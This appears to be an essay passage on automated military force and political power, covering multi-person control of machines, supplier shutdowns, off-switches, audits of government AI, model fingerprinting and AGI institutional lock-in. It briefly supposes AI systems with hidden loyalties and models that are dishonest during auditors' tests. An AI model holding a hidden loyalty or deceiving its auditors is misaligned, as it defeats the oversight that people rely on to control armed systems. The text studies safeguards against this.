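In a dictatorship, law-following machines would enforce the dictator's laws. Taiwan's opposition broke the law when it founded a party in 1986, and Chiang Ching-kuo could ignore the offence. The marchers in Leipzig had no permit. Machines that enforced every law strictly could have prevented both concessions, though they could also have protected any concession that a ruler had already written into law.

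### Control shared among several people

Another way to bind a ruler is to prevent him from commanding the machines alone. Forethought's report on coups describes two versions. Different officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general would still have to persuade other people. Or a large force could need several people's approval before it acted, with more approvals for bigger changes of plan and perhaps a court that could veto an unlawful order.

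How well this works depends on how independent the people are. Suppose five people each decide separately whether to approve an unlawful order. The probabilities are invented.

| Chance that each would approve the order | Chance of approval if all five must agree | Chance of approval if three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.2 percent | 16 percent |
| 90 percent, because the ruler appointed them | 59 percent | 99 percent |

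A ruler who can choose the five people has little to fear from them. Requiring all five to agree can also block lawful orders. If each had a 95 percent chance of approving a lawful order, the state could act only 77 percent of the time, and any one of the five could prevent it from stopping a coup by somebody else.

Suppliers could also hold some of the control. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could run a military robot while another company's could shut it down, so a hidden loyalty in one system wouldn't be enough to control the robot. Forethought also recommends a human-controlled off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. Both ideas help against a secretly disloyal machine, but they help against a ruler only if he doesn't control the second company or the switch.

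Myanmar's constitution divided votes between civilians and military officers but left all the weapons with the officers. To protect an election, people outside the government would need some control over the use of force. For example, the machines might be programmed to accept a new commander only after an independent election court and the opposition's representatives had confirmed the vote count. The opposition might refuse to confirm a fair defeat, so the court would also need a way to overrule the opposition.

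Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler limit, under which autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only a human army could deal with an uprising. The proposals on government use also mention software that would keep weapons out of certain areas. The limit would preserve the kind of refusal that mattered in Seoul. But a dictator would lose much of what fully automated enforcement offers him, so he would be unlikely to accept it unless he needed something in return.

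### Audits by courts and legislatures

Forethought also proposes keeping full records of how the government uses AI and automatically warning a court or a legislative committee when something looks suspicious. Its proposals would give Congress's own auditors more resources to inspect national security systems and let whistleblowers take secrets to Congress. AI systems may be easier to audit than people because they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other systems can search.

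Auditors could also take a digital fingerprint of a system just after training, keep copies in several places, and use them to check later that nobody had altered the system. A matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the system had been honest during the auditors' tests, so Forethought recommends also examining the training data and the code.

An audit helps only if somebody can act on what it finds. On the morning of Myanmar's coup, soldiers surrounded the compound where many lawmakers were staying, and a warning would have been no use to them by then. Audits would be more useful in the months before a coup, while a plotter was retraining machines or changing who could command them, because courts and officers might still be able to stop him. But these audits would be hard to carry out, because some government contracts don't let AI companies keep any data and much of the work that most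 needs auditing is secret.

### Why a ruler might agree

Forethought discusses safeguards mainly for democracies, where legislatures, companies and officers can insist on them before machines replace people. Even there, a head of state can argue that he is the lawful commander and that the machines should obey him, especially in a war or another emergency. Forethought answers that he couldn't remove every safeguard alone, since a supplier, for example, would have to agree to new contract terms. It also thinks some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so imperfect safeguards could still stop them. A dictator who owned his own models and chips would face fewer of these obstacles.

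A ruler with fully automated enforcement might still accept limits so that people would believe a promise, but the promise wouldn't have to be about elections. Rulers have sometimes granted the vote because people didn't trust them to keep paying. If machines made payments certain, rulers could offer only money.

In the revolt model's example, democracy leaves each rich person with about 281. If the rich could permanently bind themselves to pay a tax of about 15 percent, each would keep about 395, and each poor person would get 55, just enough to prevent a revolution. When repression carried out by people would cost the rich half their income, they would choose these payments if they could bind themselves and concede democracy if they couldn't. A binding promise of pensions to soldiers would likewise be at least as believable as a promise of the vote. AI that made promises binding could therefore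 make existing democracies more durable but new ones less likely.

Machines that enforce commitments would be more useful to a ruler who specifically wanted elections to last. Bhutan's fourth king could have used them to stop a later king from taking power back. Rivals who had agreed to settle their disputes by public vote could use them to enforce the result, and a foreign supplier could require such machines as a condition of its help. In each case, someone would already have to prefer elections to an easier private deal.

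### Bad terms that nobody can change

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to do all human work could make institutions last for millions of years. An institution could store its instructions in many places and correct any copying errors. It could start a fresh copy of the original AI system to judge each new kind of problem, and let many slightly different copies vote in case one had drifted. If it had more military and economic power than everyone else, it could stop rivals from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It would require much better control over AI systems' goals than anyone has today.

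One of their examples is an instruction to keep making decisions democratically. The same methods could keep enforcing a dictator's orders after his death.

Even a real concession can contain bad terms. Machines that enforced Myanmar's constitution faithfully might have prevented the coup of 2021. They would also have kept the officers in their 166 seats for as long as the officers wanted, and enforced the citizenship rules that kept most Rohingya, a Muslim minority, from voting in 2015. Albertus and Menaldo found that about a third of the democracies that inherited a constitution later annulled it. Some might have been unable to do so if the army had automatically defended the old text.

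People have also improved governments by breaking the law. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that the United States began by leaving Britain illegally, and Davidson concedes that even a carefully written rule about obeying the law might fix too much in place. Governments can't avoid the problem by giving the machines no rule, because when part of a country tries to secede, doing nothing is also a response. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues adds that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules, and that designers would have to decide whether machines should follow a law's exact words or its purpose.

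A narrower rule could have machines protect only free elections and the transfer of command to the winner, and let voters change everything else. Forethought mentions a similar minimum, under which government AI would refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits that this is hard to judge.

Someone would still need a way to correct the narrow rule. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional change twice, with an election in between. If machines accepted changes only after a similar process, people could correct bad terms, and a ruler who wanted to abolish elections would first have to win one.
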